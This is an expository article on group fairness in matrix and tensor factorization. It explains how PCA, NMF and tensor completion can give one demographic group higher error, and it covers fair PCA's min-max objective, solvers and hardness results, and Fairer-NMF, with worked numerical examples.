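# Group fairness in matrix and tensor factorization

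## How factorization works and why it can fail one group

Matrix factorization methods approximate a large table of numbers by the product of two much smaller tables. Researchers use them to summarise surveys and medical records, and shops and streaming services use them to predict what customers will think of products they haven't tried. Tensor factorization extends the idea to tables with three or more dimensions. Both usually minimize the total error over the whole table. When the rows are people, that total can be low while the error for one group, such as women or disabled students, is high. The smaller tables may also contain information about who belongs to which group, even if nobody entered it. Work on group fairness in factorization tries to correct one or the other of these problems. The property that defines the groups, such as sex, race, age or disability, is called the sensitive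 attribute.

### Factoring a matrix

Let $X$ be a table with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, one row per person and one column per film, survey question or other feature. A factorization replaces it by a product,

$$X \approx WH, \qquad \hat{x}_{ij} = \sum_{s=1}^{r} w_{is}\,h_{sj},$$

where $W$ has $r$ numbers for each person and $H$ has $r$ numbers for each film. These numbers are the latent factors, $W$ and $H$ are the factor matrices, and $r$ is the rank. A table of 1,000 people by 500 films has 500,000 entries, while at rank 10 the two factor matrices together hold only 15,000 numbers. Most of the detail has to go, and what survives depends on the fitting criterion. This is nearly always the squared reconstruction error

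$$\|X-WH\|^2=\sum_{i,j}(x_{ij}-\hat{x}_{ij})^2 .$$

When a table is complete, its best rank-$r$ approximation can be computed exactly. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces ordered by size, and the sum of the $r$ largest pieces has the smallest squared error of any table of rank $r$. This result is the Eckart–Young theorem, which Frolov and Oseledets (2016) set out in *Tensor Methods and Recommender Systems*. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the geometric view of the same calculation. It projects the rows onto the $r$-dimensional subspace that gives the smallest squared error, usually after subtracting the column averages. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) requires $W$ and $H$ to be non-negative, so the factors can be read as themes that add up, but the exact solution is no longer available and the fit depends on where the search starts.

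Ratings tables are mostly empty, since nobody watches more than a sliver of a film catalogue. The singular value decomposition is undefined on a table with holes, and filling the holes with guesses beforehand is expensive and can distort the data. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, therefore describe models that fit the known ratings only. Each user $u$ has a vector $p_u$ and each film $i$ a vector $q_i$, typically of 20 to 100 factors, and the system solves

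$$\min_{p,q}\sum_{(u,i)\in K}(r_{ui}-q_i^{\top}p_u)^2+\lambda\left(\|q_i\|^2+\|p_u\|^2\right),$$

where $K$ is the set of known ratings. The $\lambda$ term penalises large factors, which keeps the model from memorising the few ratings it has. With both sets of vectors unknown the problem is not convex, but if the film vectors stay fixed, finding the user vectors is ordinary least squares, and the reverse holds too. Alternating least squares goes back and forth between the two until the error stops falling.

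After the fit, the product $q_i^{\top}p_u$ gives a predicted rating for every pair of user and film, including pairs with no rating. Filling in the table this way is called completion. To measure the completion error, researchers hide some known entries during fitting and compare them with the predictions.

### Tensors and the CP decomposition

A ratings matrix has no place for the date. With one added, the data form a three-way tensor whose entry $x_{ijk}$ records what user $i$ did with item $j$ at time $k$. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2010), in *Temporal Collaborative Filtering with Bayesian Probabilistic Tensor Factorization*, took this route for a sales prediction problem, adding factors for time to those for the other dimensions. The CP decomposition (short for CANDECOMP/PARAFAC) gives every user, item and time a vector of $r$ numbers and multiplies them in triples:

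$$\hat{x}_{ijk}=\sum_{s=1}^{r}a_{is}\,b_{js}\,c_{ks}.$$

Suppose one factor corresponds to Christmas music, and a listener has a value of 2 on it, an artist 3 and December 0.5. Multiplied together, these values add 3 to the prediction. June has a value of only 0.01, so the same listener and artist add 0.06 in that month. *Tensor Decompositions and Applications* (Kolda and Bader, 2009) describes CP as a sum of rank-one tensors, one for each factor.

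Missing entries need the same treatment as in the matrix case. Acar, Dunlavy and colleagues (2010), in *Scalable Tensor Factorizations for Incomplete Data*, pose CP as a weighted least-squares problem that models only the known entries. However, the Eckart–Young guarantee does not carry over to CP. Frolov and Oseledets point out that keeping only the first few terms of an exact CP decomposition may not give the best approximation of that lower rank, and that finding a best one is an ill-posed problem without a constraint or penalty on the factors.

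Real tensors can be extremely sparse. *Improving Group Fairness in Tensor Completion via Imbalance Mitigating Entity Augmentation* (Ahn, Jang and Papalexakis, 2025) uses a tensor of 853 users, 2,964 artists and 1,586 time points from the music service LastFM. It has about four billion cells but only 143,107 recorded interactions, or about one for every 28,000 cells. The paper's CP model, which has rank 10, describes the whole tensor with 54,030 numbers. Users are the sensitive mode, which is the dimension whose entities carry the sensitive attribute, here gender.

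### The ordinary loss, group by group

Sort the rows of $X$ so that each group $g$ forms a block $X_g$, with a matching block $W_g$ of the people's factors. Squared error adds up over rows, so

$$\|X-WH\|^2=\sum_{g}\|X_g-W_gH\|^2 .$$

Kassab, George and colleagues (2024) write the NMF loss in this form in *Towards a Fairer Non-negative Matrix Factorization*. Each group has its own $W_g$, which can be fit without affecting the other groups, but all groups share $H$ and compete over the $r$ patterns it contains. For PCA, Xu, Yang and Wood (2026), in *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis*, write the corresponding quantity as a weighted average of the groups' mean errors, $\sum_g q_g R_g$. If the weights $q_g$ are population shares, a group with a tenth of the people gets a tenth of the weight.

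A table with 100 people and two features is enough to see the consequence. Ninety people have the row (1, 0), ten have the row (0, 2), and the model may keep one factor. It replaces each row by the nearest point on a single line through the origin. (The column averages stay in; with only two distinct rows, subtracting them would put everybody on one line and the problem would vanish.) The squares along the first axis sum to 90 × 1 = 90 and those along the second to 10 × 4 = 40, so a line at angle $\theta$ to the first axis leaves a total error of

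$$90\sin^2\theta+40\cos^2\theta .$$

This is smallest at $\theta=0$, so the best rank-1 fit keeps only the first axis. The majority's error is 0. The fit reconstructs every minority row as (0, 0), which gives an error of 4 per person and 40 in total. The average error over all 100 people is 0.4, which matches neither group's error.

The majority determines the factor in this table because it is larger, but its lead is smaller than the 90-to-10 split suggests. Each minority row counts four times as much as a majority row because its one non-zero value is twice as large, so the sums of squares are 90 and 40. With 79 people in the majority and 21 in the minority, the sums would be 79 and 84, the line would lie along the second axis, and the model would lose the majority's data. The same would happen at 90 to 10 if the minority's value were 4 instead of 2, since the sums would be 90 and 160.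 A small group with large values can therefore determine the factor, and changing the units of one column can change which group the model describes.

A group with simpler structure also has an advantage, even when the groups are equal in size and magnitude. Kassab and colleagues built a test table with 12 columns and two groups of 500 rows. Rows in the first group are drawn at random from six patterns, each with a single 1 in one of the first six columns. Rows in the second are drawn from three patterns, each with a 1 in two of the other six columns. Their experiments scale every column to length 1, so each group has a sum of squares of 6. But a factor that matches one of the second group's patterns covers two columns and removes 2 units of error, while a factor for the first group removes only 1. The best fit at rank 3 therefore rebuilds the second group perfectly and the first not at all.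 Rank 6 would be enough for the first group alone, but the best fit to both groups at that rank still misses half of the first group's sum of squares, which is a relative error of 71% (the square root of one half). In their runs of ordinary NMF, error also stayed large for the six-pattern group at rank 6, although NMF on that group alone rebuilt it well.

Their other test table has three groups of the same size. Two share the same three patterns, with a little noise added to one of the two groups, and the third has three patterns of its own. At ranks up to 3, the third group usually had the larger error. The two similar groups affect $H$ like a single group of 1,000 rows, which creates an imbalance that the group sizes don't show.

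Such gaps also occur in real data. *The Price of Fair PCA* (Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues, 2018) found that on several data sets PCA reconstructed one population less accurately than another, for example in comparisons of women versus men and less versus more educated people. This could happen even when the two samples were of similar size, so collecting equal samples does not prevent it. The same arithmetic applies to columns. *When Collaborative Filtering is not Collaborative* (2023) reports that the leading components of PCA lack information about less popular items and tend to specialise in individual popular items instead of capturing similarities between items. That analysis needs no group labels, but a group that prefers unpopular items would presumably be served worse.

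### Fewer observed entries

Size, magnitude and complexity matter even in a complete table, and missing data add a separate problem. In completion, the loss covers only known entries, so a group's weight depends on how many of its entries are known. A group of heavy users therefore pulls the shared item factors towards itself, which is the size effect again. Missing data also affect the group's own factors. A user with three ratings supplies three equations for, say, ten unknown numbers, and the penalty term determines the rest by pulling them towards zero. Such a user would get poor predictions even if the item factors suited the user's group perfectly, and neither a higher rank nor a heavier weight in the loss would supply the missing information. *Probabilistic Matrix Factorization* (Mnih and Salakhutdinov, 2007) identified users with very few ratings as a weak point of many recommenders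 of the time.

Ahn and colleagues give the two mechanisms separate names. "Imbalance bias" is the higher error of a group with few observed entries, and "group bias" is a model's tendency to favour the majority when the majority's entries matter most for the overall error. To test the role of sparsity, they kept a random 10% or 5% of the minority's observed entries, and they report that the error gap between groups widens as the imbalance grows. This comparison is cleaner than one between different data sets because the people and their tastes stay the same. But deleting entries also lowers the minority's weight in the loss, so the experiment shows both mechanisms at once.

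Entry counts are also ambiguous. In the LastFM tensor, men account for 93,316 interactions and women for 49,791. This gap could arise because the sample includes fewer women or because each woman listened less. Collecting more data per person would help mainly in the second case.

### Two goals

Some proposals aim for similar error across groups. The simplest measure is the error gap, the difference between the groups' average errors. Xu and colleagues object that some groups are harder than others to fit with any model of rank $r$, so unequal errors don't necessarily mean that the shared model fits one group worse than it could. Following Samadi and colleagues, they use the excess error, which is a group's error minus its error under a model of the same rank fitted to that group alone. In the 100-person table, the two measures agree because each group alone fits exactly on one line, so its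 excess error equals its error. A tilted line would make both groups' errors 0.8 per person.

Other proposals aim for factors or predictions that reveal nothing about the group. Ordinary factorization may produce factors that do reveal it. When Koren and colleagues factorized the Netflix ratings, the first factor ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films for a male or adolescent audience to serious films with strong female leads, so a user's position on it is probably a clue to the user's sex. For predictions, the usual condition is demographic parity, also called statistical parity, which requires the prediction $\hat{Y}$ to be statistically independent of the sensitive attribute $Z$, so that $\Pr(\hat{Y}=y\mid Z=z)=\Pr(\hat{Y}=y)$ for every group $z$ and every value $y$.

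Kleindessner, Donini and colleagues (2023) pursue this goal in *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning*. Ideally no function of the projected data could predict the group, but a linear projection cannot always achieve that. They therefore require only that no linear function of the projected data correlates with the group, which means that the group averages must coincide after projection. For the 100 people, (1, 0) and (0, 2) project to the same point only on the line in the direction (2, 1). Everyone then has the same factor and the same rebuilt row, (0.8, 0.4), so the output cannot be used to tell the groups apart. The error is 0.2 for each person in the majority and 3.2 for each in the minority. The total is 50, against 40 for the ordinary fit.

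The advantage of hiding the group is that any later model trained on the factors inherits the property, whoever builds it. However, hiding the group reduces accuracy wherever the attribute is informative. Kleindessner and colleagues accept that a classifier satisfying demographic parity cannot be perfectly accurate when the true rates differ between groups, and Ahn and colleagues consider the condition appropriate only for tasks unrelated to the sensitive attribute. Hiding the group and equalising the errors are also separate goals, and achieving one does not guarantee the other. A model can reconstruct two groups' data equally well from completely different factors, and factors that hide the group can still fit one group's data much better than the other's.

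## Fair PCA: minimizing the worst group's excess error

Like ordinary PCA, fair PCA uses one subspace for everybody. Under the rule Samadi and colleagues proposed in 2018, it chooses the subspace on which the worst-off group loses least compared with having a subspace of its own, even if this increases the total error.

The ordinary rule is easiest to compare in matrix form. Let $V$ be a matrix with $n$ rows and $r$ columns, where the columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Then $P=VV^{\top}$ projects every row onto the subspace that the columns span, and the rebuilt table is $XP$. By Pythagoras, each row's squared length splits into a part that the projection keeps and a part that it loses, so

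$$\|X-XP\|^2=\|X\|^2-\operatorname{tr}(V^{\top}X^{\top}X\,V).$$

Minimizing the error therefore means maximizing the sum of squares that the subspace captures. The columns of the best $V$ are the eigenvectors of $X^{\top}X$ with the $r$ largest eigenvalues. When the rows of $X$ are divided into groups, $X^{\top}X$ is the sum of the group matrices $X_g^{\top}X_g$. Ordinary PCA depends only on this sum, so it gives the same answer however unevenly the groups contribute to the sum.

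### Faces and credit records

Samadi and colleagues found the gap between women and men under ordinary PCA in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of face photographs. Each photograph has 42 × 42 pixels and becomes a row of 1,764 numbers. At 20 dimensions, the gap reached about 10% of the total reconstruction error. It remained when they averaged over 20 samples of 1,000 faces in which each face was equally likely to be a man's or a woman's. They found the gap by education in their other data set, records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan.

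*Multi-Criteria Dimensionality Reduction with Applications to Fairness* (Tantipongpipat, Samadi and colleagues, 2019) found that the excess error for women's faces was about 5 to 10 times that for men's. This is compatible with a gap of only 10% in total error. Twenty numbers cannot describe a 1,764-pixel photograph well, so most of the total error would remain even if each sex had its own subspace, and the excess error leaves that part out.

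Fitting a separate subspace to each group would remove the conflict, but Samadi and colleagues rule this out because using different models for different populations raises legal and ethical concerns. It would also make a woman's factors impossible to compare with a man's, because the two sets would measure different things.

### The min-max objective

For a group $g$ of $m_g$ people, let $\hat{X}_g$ be the best rank-$r$ approximation of that group's rows alone. The group's excess error under a shared projection $P$ is

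$$E_g(P)=\frac{1}{m_g}\left(\|X_g-X_gP\|^2-\|X_g-\hat{X}_g\|^2\right).$$

It is never negative, and it is zero when the shared subspace is as good for the group as its own best one. Dividing by $m_g$ makes it an average per person, so a group's size no longer affects its weight. Fair PCA then solves

$$\min_{P}\;\max_{g}\;E_g(P)$$

over all projections of rank $r$.

Minimizing the largest raw error instead of the largest excess error can leave one group's error unchecked when another group is harder to compress. Suppose half of group A has the row (1, 0) and half has (0, 1), everyone in group B has the row (0.5, 0), and the model may keep one line through the origin. Every line leaves group A with an average error of 0.5, while group B's error ranges from 0 to 0.25. The largest raw error is therefore 0.5 for every line, including both the vertical line, which loses all of B's data, and the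 horizontal line, which loses none of it. Minimizing the largest excess error selects the horizontal line, because A's excess is zero on every line and B's is zero only on the horizontal one.

If A's second row is (0, 1.1) instead of (0, 1), the vertical line minimizes the raw objective. This lowers A's error from 0.605 to 0.5 and raises B's from 0 to 0.25. Minimizing the largest excess error gives a tilted line on which each group's error is about 0.07 higher than on its own best line.

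With two groups, every solution of the min-max problem gives both groups the same excess error. Samadi and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Suppose group A had the larger excess at the optimum. A would still have the larger excess after a slight rotation of the subspace, so a slight rotation that reduced A's error would improve on the optimum. No such rotation can exist, so the subspace is a local minimum of A's error. Every local minimum of the PCA error is global, so this subspace is the best one for A and A's excess is zero. Group B's excess would then have to be negative, which is impossible.

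This result also rules out levelling down when there are two groups. If ordinary PCA gives them unequal excess errors, its subspace is not a min-max solution, and switching to one must reduce the larger excess error. The better-served group's excess error usually rises. In the face data, the common excess error under fair PCA was roughly midway between the two groups' values under ordinary PCA. Samadi and colleagues measured only how well the projection reconstructed the data, not whether a model later trained on the factors would also work better for women.

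Excess error ignores any error that a group would have under its own model, however large. A person whose record is badly distorted may not care that a model fit only to her group would have distorted it too. The benchmark error is also measured on the same data used to fit the group's model, so for a small group it will be lower than it would be on new people from that group, and the group's measured excess will be too high. In the extreme case, a group with no more people than the rank has a benchmark error of zero, so its excess error equals its raw error.

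### The 100 people again

In the table of 90 rows (1, 0) and 10 rows (0, 2), excess error equals error. On a line at angle $\theta$ to the first axis, each person in the majority has error $\sin^2\theta$ and each person in the minority has error $4\cos^2\theta$. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which happens at $\cos^2\theta=0.2$, on the line in the direction (1, 2). Everyone then has an error of 0.8.

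| Fit | Error per person, majority | Error per person, minority | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PCA, rank 1 | 0 | 4 | 40 |
| Fair PCA, rank 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 80 |
| Either, rank 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The minority's total error falls by 32 and the majority's rises by 72, so the total across both groups doubles. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on how much priority the worst-off group deserves, which can't be settled mathematically. Adding a second factor removes the trade-off, so a higher rank is worth trying, where storage or simplicity allows, before accepting a higher error for most people. The fair line also differs from the line in the direction (2, 1) that hides group membership.

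The fair line is more stable than the ordinary PCA line. Ordinary PCA keeps the first axis when the majority has 81 people but the second when it has 79, so two samples from the same population can give entirely different factors. The fair line does not change because it depends on the rows, not on how many people have each one. Tantipongpipat and colleagues show the same effect with repeated random samples from two groups whose data lie in perpendicular directions. The groups' captured variances varied widely from trial to trial under ordinary PCA, but maximizing the smaller of the two kept them stable.

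### The algorithm and its extra dimension

Ordinary PCA needs only one eigenvector calculation, whereas the min-max problem has no such closed-form solution. The excess error itself is simple, since it is a linear function of $P$:

$$E_g(P)=\frac{1}{m_g}\left(\|\hat{X}_g\|^2-\operatorname{tr}(X_g^{\top}X_g\,P)\right).$$

Fair PCA is difficult to optimize because the set of allowed matrices is not convex. A rank-$r$ projection has $r$ eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, and the average of two different projections is not a projection. Standard methods of convex optimization therefore don't apply.

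Samadi and colleagues get around this in three steps. They begin by allowing every symmetric matrix $P$ whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to at most $r$. This larger set is convex, and the problem becomes a semidefinite program, a type of optimization over matrices that computers can solve in polynomial time:

$$\min_{P,\,z}\; z\quad\text{subject to}\quad z\ge E_g(P)\ \text{for every } g,\quad \operatorname{tr}(P)\le r,\quad 0\preceq P\preceq I.$$

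Every true rank-$r$ projection is still allowed, so the best $z$ is at least as good as the best value these projections achieve. But the solution may have many fractional eigenvalues, and therefore a rank far above $r$.

A linear program then reduces the number of fractional eigenvalues. It keeps the solution's eigenvectors $u_1,\dots,u_n$ fixed and chooses new eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ to minimize $z$ under the same constraints. It has $n+1$ unknowns, counting $z$, so at least $n+1$ constraints hold with equality at a corner of its feasible region. With two groups, at most three of these are the group constraints and the limit on the sum, so at least $n-2$ of them fix an eigenvalue at 0 or 1. This leaves at most two fractional eigenvalues. If there are two, they add up to 1 and another $r-1$ eigenvalues equal 1, giving $r+1$ dimensions, hence the extra dimension in the paper's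 title.

The last step turns the fractional eigenvalues into a map of the data. Multiplying a coordinate by $c$ leaves a fraction $(1-c)^2$ of its square as error. In the relaxed problem, this fraction is $1-\lambda$, so the algorithm matches it by setting $c=1-\sqrt{1-\lambda}$. The final map has rank at most $r+1$, and its largest excess error is no higher than that of the best rank-$r$ projection.

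For the 100 people at rank 1, the semidefinite program can return the diagonal matrix with entries 0.2 and 0.8. Its value is $z=0.8$, the same as for the fair line. The rounding step multiplies the first coordinate by about 0.106 and the second by about 0.553. Majority rows become (0.106, 0), minority rows become (0, 1.106), and everyone's error is 0.8. The guarantee holds, but the result is poor. The map uses two dimensions, and an ordinary rank-2 fit would have no error.

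### Fewer extra dimensions

Tantipongpipat and colleagues showed that the extra dimension is unnecessary for two groups. They examined corners of the semidefinite program itself, in which the eigenvectors can rotate as well as the eigenvalues change. In the 100-person example, the off-diagonal entry of $P$ can take any value between −0.4 and 0.4 without changing either group's error. At either end the matrix has rank 1, and at 0.4 it is the projection onto the direction (1, 2). A solution with an off-diagonal entry of zero lies halfway between two projections, and an algorithm can move it to one of them without changing the objective.

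The general argument is a matter of counting. Suppose a solution has $q$ fractional eigenvalues. The part of $P$ that belongs to them is a symmetric $q\times q$ matrix with $q(q+1)/2$ free entries. With $k$ groups there are $k$ equations to preserve, one for the trace and $k-1$ for the groups other than the one being improved. If the free entries outnumber the equations, the matrix can move in two opposite directions without breaking any of them, so it isn't a corner. At a corner, therefore, $q(q+1)/2\le k$. At most $r-1$ further eigenvalues can equal 1, which gives a rank of at most

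$$r+\left\lfloor\sqrt{2k+\tfrac14}-\tfrac32\right\rfloor .$$

The added term is 0 for two groups. Three groups need at most one extra dimension, six need at most two, and ten need at most three. The earlier argument of Samadi and colleagues allowed $k-1$ extra dimensions, which is nine for ten groups.

In practice, solutions rarely reached the bound. Tantipongpipat and colleagues split the credit customers into either four or six groups by education and sex, and a census data set on income into five groups by race. Almost all solutions had exactly the target rank, and the others exceeded it by one. When a solution exceeds a firm rank limit, they lower the target and solve the problem again until the result fits.

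### Three or more groups

With three groups, two of the convenient properties fail. The excess errors need not be equal at the optimum, and the relaxed problem may have a better value than any true projection. Tantipongpipat and colleagues give an example with three groups in two dimensions, described by the matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\quad\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

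in place of $X_g^{\top}X_g$. The best single direction has a largest excess error of 1.298, while the relaxed problem reaches 1.060. On that direction, the second and third groups have an excess of about 1.30 and the first has only 0.34. The direction (0, 1) would lower those two to about 0.62 and 1.00, but it would raise the first group's excess to about 1.62.

The problem also becomes hard to solve as the number of groups grows. Tantipongpipat and colleagues prove that a closely related problem, maximizing the smallest variance captured for any group, is NP-hard even at rank 1 if the number of groups is unlimited. An efficient algorithm for it would also solve max-cut, the problem of dividing a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them. They give a polynomial-time algorithm for when the number of groups and the rank are both fixed, but its exponent grows with the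 square of the rank, so it is mainly of theoretical interest.

Song, Vakilian and colleagues (2024), in *On Socially Fair Low-Rank Approximation and Column Subset Selection*, prove a stronger kind of hardness. They study the problem

$$\min_{V}\;\max_{g}\;\|X_g-X_gVV^{\top}\|,$$

which uses each group's total raw error, with no division by group size and no benchmark. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a solution within any constant factor of the best one unless P = NP. Under the exponential time hypothesis, a standard stronger assumption, the time needed for such a guarantee grows exponentially in some power of the rank.

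The proof uses groups that contain a single data point each, with the number of groups growing along with the rank. A single point always fits perfectly on some line, so its excess error equals its raw error. The objective is then to minimize the largest distance from any point to the subspace, which earlier work had shown is hard to approximate. The objective of Samadi and colleagues is therefore also hard to approximate when there are many tiny groups. With only two groups, such as women and men, the problem can be solved exactly in polynomial time.

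For real comparisons, the choice of objective matters more than the hardness. Without division by group size, the majority and minority in the 100-person table would have total errors of $90\sin^2\theta$ and $40\cos^2\theta$. The larger total is smallest when the two are equal, but the minority's error is then about 2.77 per person, compared with 0.31 for the majority. Song and colleagues note that rescaling each group's data beforehand can account for other normalizations, such as error relative to the group's own best error. This works for ratios to a benchmark, but not for fair PCA, which subtracts the benchmark.

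They also give two approximation algorithms. One comes within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the best value. It guesses a target for the largest error, compresses the columns with a random matrix, and checks whether a system of polynomial equations has a solution that meets the target. It lowers the target by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ and repeats until the check fails. The running time is polynomial in the number of rows but exponential in a polynomial of the rank, the number of groups and $1/\varepsilon$.

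The other algorithm always runs in polynomial time, but it may use a rank of order $k\,(\log\log k)(\log^2 d)$ instead of the target rank $k$, where $d$ is the number of columns. Its error may also exceed the best possible by a factor that grows with $k$ and $d$. The guarantee is useful only for very wide tables. The credit data has 23 columns, so $\log^2 d$ is about 10, and the permitted rank soon reaches the number of columns, at which point the algorithm no longer compresses the data.

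Song and colleagues tested this algorithm on the credit data with sex as the sensitive attribute. On small samples of 2 to 21 rows at rank 1, it sometimes reduced the largest group error to less than 0.6 of its value under ordinary low-rank approximation. These figures are the best of 10,000 runs for each setting. On samples of 1,000 rows, most results were also better than the ordinary fit, but the algorithm could use twice the rank, which would help any method. Song and colleagues call the experiments a proof of concept, and the results are not strong evidence of a practical advantage.

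### Faster solvers

The semidefinite program was the main practical obstacle to fair PCA. Its worst-case running time grows as the 6.5th power of the number of columns. In the experiments of Tantipongpipat and colleagues, one run took under half a second on the 23 columns of the credit data but 10 to 15 seconds on the 59 columns of the income data. The numbers of people and groups made little difference to the running time.

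Samadi and colleagues therefore used a quicker approximate method in their experiments. Each round runs ordinary PCA with a weight on each group's data, then raises the weight of the group with the larger loss. The method usually converged within 10 to 20 rounds. With two groups, the only unknown is the share of the weight that goes to one of them, and Tantipongpipat and colleagues pointed out that a binary search could find it.

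Shen, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Convexity of Fair PCA and Fast Solver via Eigenvalue Optimization*, explain why one number is enough and build an exact solver on it. They plot each possible projection as a point in the plane, with group A's excess error on one axis and group B's on the other. The projections themselves do not form a convex set, but with more than two columns these points do. The fair solution is the place where the diagonal, on which the errors are equal, first enters the set. Each weight $t$ between 0 and 1 picks out a point on the edge of the set, which comes from the top $r$ eigenvectors of

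$$\frac{t}{m_A}X_A^{\top}X_A+\frac{1-t}{m_B}X_B^{\top}X_B .$$

The right $t$ maximizes a concave function of one variable, so a standard line search finds it reliably. Two-group fair PCA is therefore ordinary PCA with the right group weights, which are generally not equal. In the 100-person table, equal weights would select the second axis and lose the majority's data completely, because the minority's rows are longer. The correct weight on the majority is 0.8. At that weight all lines tie, and a further step must pick the one that gives the two groups equal errors. Shen and colleagues provide such a step but never needed it on real data.

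The table compares running times in seconds, measured on a laptop. The semidefinite method is the approximate version from 2018.

| Data set (columns) | Rank | Ordinary PCA | Eigenvalue search | Semidefinite method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit customers (23) | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Crop measurements (173) | 60 | 1.05 | 1.23 | 12.97 |
| Faces (1,764) | 50 | 4.82 | 6.68 | 53.99 |
| Faces (1,764) | 200 | 4.68 | 8.71 | 58.20 |

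Across all the tests, the new solver took between 5% and 86% longer than ordinary PCA, and the two groups' excess errors agreed to within one part in 100,000. The semidefinite method was slower and less exact, and in a number of tests its solution exceeded the target rank. Total reconstruction error rose by between 0.01% and 20.44% compared with ordinary PCA, depending on the data set and the rank. The doubling in the 100-person table is therefore much worse than any increase seen in the real data.

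Shen and colleagues leave the case of four or more groups open, and say that the method extends to three groups if the table has more than two columns. The three-group example above shows that the extension to three groups does not always work. Adding a third column of zeros leaves the example's two values at 1.298 and 1.060, but they would be equal if the set of attainable errors were convex.

*Fair PCA, One Component at a Time* (2025) addresses the fact that min-max solutions of different ranks need not be nested. An analyst who computes ten ordinary principal components can drop the last five and still have the best rank-5 fit, but the rank-5 min-max subspace may not lie inside the rank-10 one. The paper's method adds components one by one and keeps the groups' losses in balance at each step. On two groups from the COMPAS data, which come from a US tool for predicting reoffending, the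 balance held at every rank below 8. The method ran in less than 3 seconds on every data set in the study. It often matched or beat the semidefinite method even on excess error, which the semidefinite method is meant to minimize. An exact solver could not be beaten on excess error for two groups, so the semidefinite solutions had presumably stopped short of the optimum in that case too.

### Partial corrections and unknown groups

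Fair PCA as Samadi and colleagues define it gives no weight to the average error. *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis* instead minimizes the average error plus $\lambda$ times the largest excess error. At $\lambda=0$ this is ordinary PCA, and larger values put more emphasis on the worst-off group. The paper computes the solution using the same relaxation to eigenvalues between 0 and 1.

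The result can change abruptly as $\lambda$ changes gradually. In the 100-person table, the ordinary line has an average error of 0.4 and a largest excess of 4, while the fair line has 0.8 for both. The penalized totals are $0.4+4\lambda$ and $0.8+0.8\lambda$, which are equal at $\lambda=0.125$. The ordinary line is best below that value, and the fair line is best above it. Lines in between are never better than both. Real data with many columns will probably allow more compromise, but an analyst should compute the group errors at several values of $\lambda$ before choosing one.

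All these methods require group labels. *Identifying Representational Biases in Datasets Using PCA* (2026) instead searches for the division of the data into two parts with the largest difference in reconstruction loss. For a fixed projection, this only requires sorting the rows by error and putting the half with the larger errors in one group. The search could reveal a badly served group that nobody had thought to label. But sorting by error produces a gap in any data set where errors vary, even if they vary at random. The split is evidence of unfairness only if the people in the high-error half have something in common, such as their age or where they live.

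## Fairer non-negative matrix factorization

PCA's factors can contain negative numbers, which are hard to interpret when the data are word counts or blood pressures. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) allows only non-negative factors, but this constraint complicates the min-max approach because even the best fit to a single group is hard to compute.

Kassab and colleagues adapted the min-max objective of fair PCA to NMF in 2024, and the journal version, *Fairer non-negative matrix factorization* (2026), keeps it. They call the method Fairer-NMF rather than fair NMF because they expect it to give fairer results only in some applications.

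### Topics and the difficulty of the best fit

Analysts often use NMF to find topics in a collection of texts. Each row of $X$ is a document and each column is a word. Each row of $H$ is a topic, which is a list of weighted words, and each row of $W$ gives the amount of each topic in one document. Topics can only add up, so a topic that includes the word "engine" adds some weight for "engine" to every document that contains the topic. The same interpretation applies to survey answers and medical records, where a topic is a set of answers or symptoms that tend to occur together.

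Ruling out subtraction can raise the number of factors a table needs. Take four documents and four words, with a 1 where a document contains a word:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first and last rows have the same sum as the two middle rows, so any row can be computed from the other three, and three ordinary factors reproduce the table exactly. Three non-negative factors cannot, because the 1s in row 1, column 1; row 2, column 3; row 3, column 2; and row 4, column 4 each need a separate topic. If one topic contributed to two of these 1s, it would contain both words and both documents would use it, so each document would have to contain both words. But in every pair, at least one document lacks the other's word.

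The number of ways to group a table's entries into topics grows very quickly with the size of the table. Computing the smallest rank at which a table has an exact non-negative factorization is NP-hard, and so is finding the best approximation at a given rank. In practice, analysts start from random factors and improve them until the error stops falling, which may happen well short of the best fit.

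One way to improve the factors is alternating least squares with the added requirement that the solutions be non-negative. Another is the multiplicative update,

$$W\leftarrow W\odot\frac{XH^{\top}}{WHH^{\top}},\qquad H\leftarrow H\odot\frac{W^{\top}X}{W^{\top}WH},$$

where $\odot$ and the fractions work entry by entry. An entry grows where the reconstruction is too small and shrinks where it is too large. The entries never become negative, because the method only multiplies non-negative numbers. For the same reason, an entry that reaches zero stays there.

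### The objective

Let $B_g$ be an estimate of the error that group $g$ would have under an NMF model of its own at the same rank. Fairer-NMF solves

$$\min_{W,H\ge 0}\;\max_g\;\frac{\|X_g-W_gH\|-B_g}{\|X_g\|}.$$

The fraction is a form of excess error. Unlike the one in fair PCA, it divides by the norm of the group's data (the square root of the sum of squares) instead of the number of people, and it uses the errors rather than their squares.

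The division changes the answer for the table of 90 rows (1, 0) and 10 rows (0, 2). Each group alone fits exactly at rank 1, so $B_g=0$ for both. On a line at angle $\theta$ to the first axis, the majority's relative error is $\sin\theta$ and the minority's is $\cos\theta$. The larger of the two is smallest at 45 degrees, along (1, 1). Both groups then lose half of their sum of squares, which is a squared error of 0.5 per person in the majority and 2 in the minority. Fair PCA gave everyone a squared error of 0.8. Doubling all the values in one group would move the fair PCA line but not the Fairer-NMF line, because Fairer-NMF gives a group no extra weight for having larger values.

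The choice between errors and squared errors matters when some groups are harder to compress than others. Suppose one group's relative error rises from 85% under its own model to 90% under the shared one, and another's rises from 0 to 5%. Both have an excess of 5 percentage points, but the first group loses a further 8.75% of its sum of squares and the second only 0.25%. Fairer-NMF therefore protects groups that are easy to compress more than a rule based on squares would.

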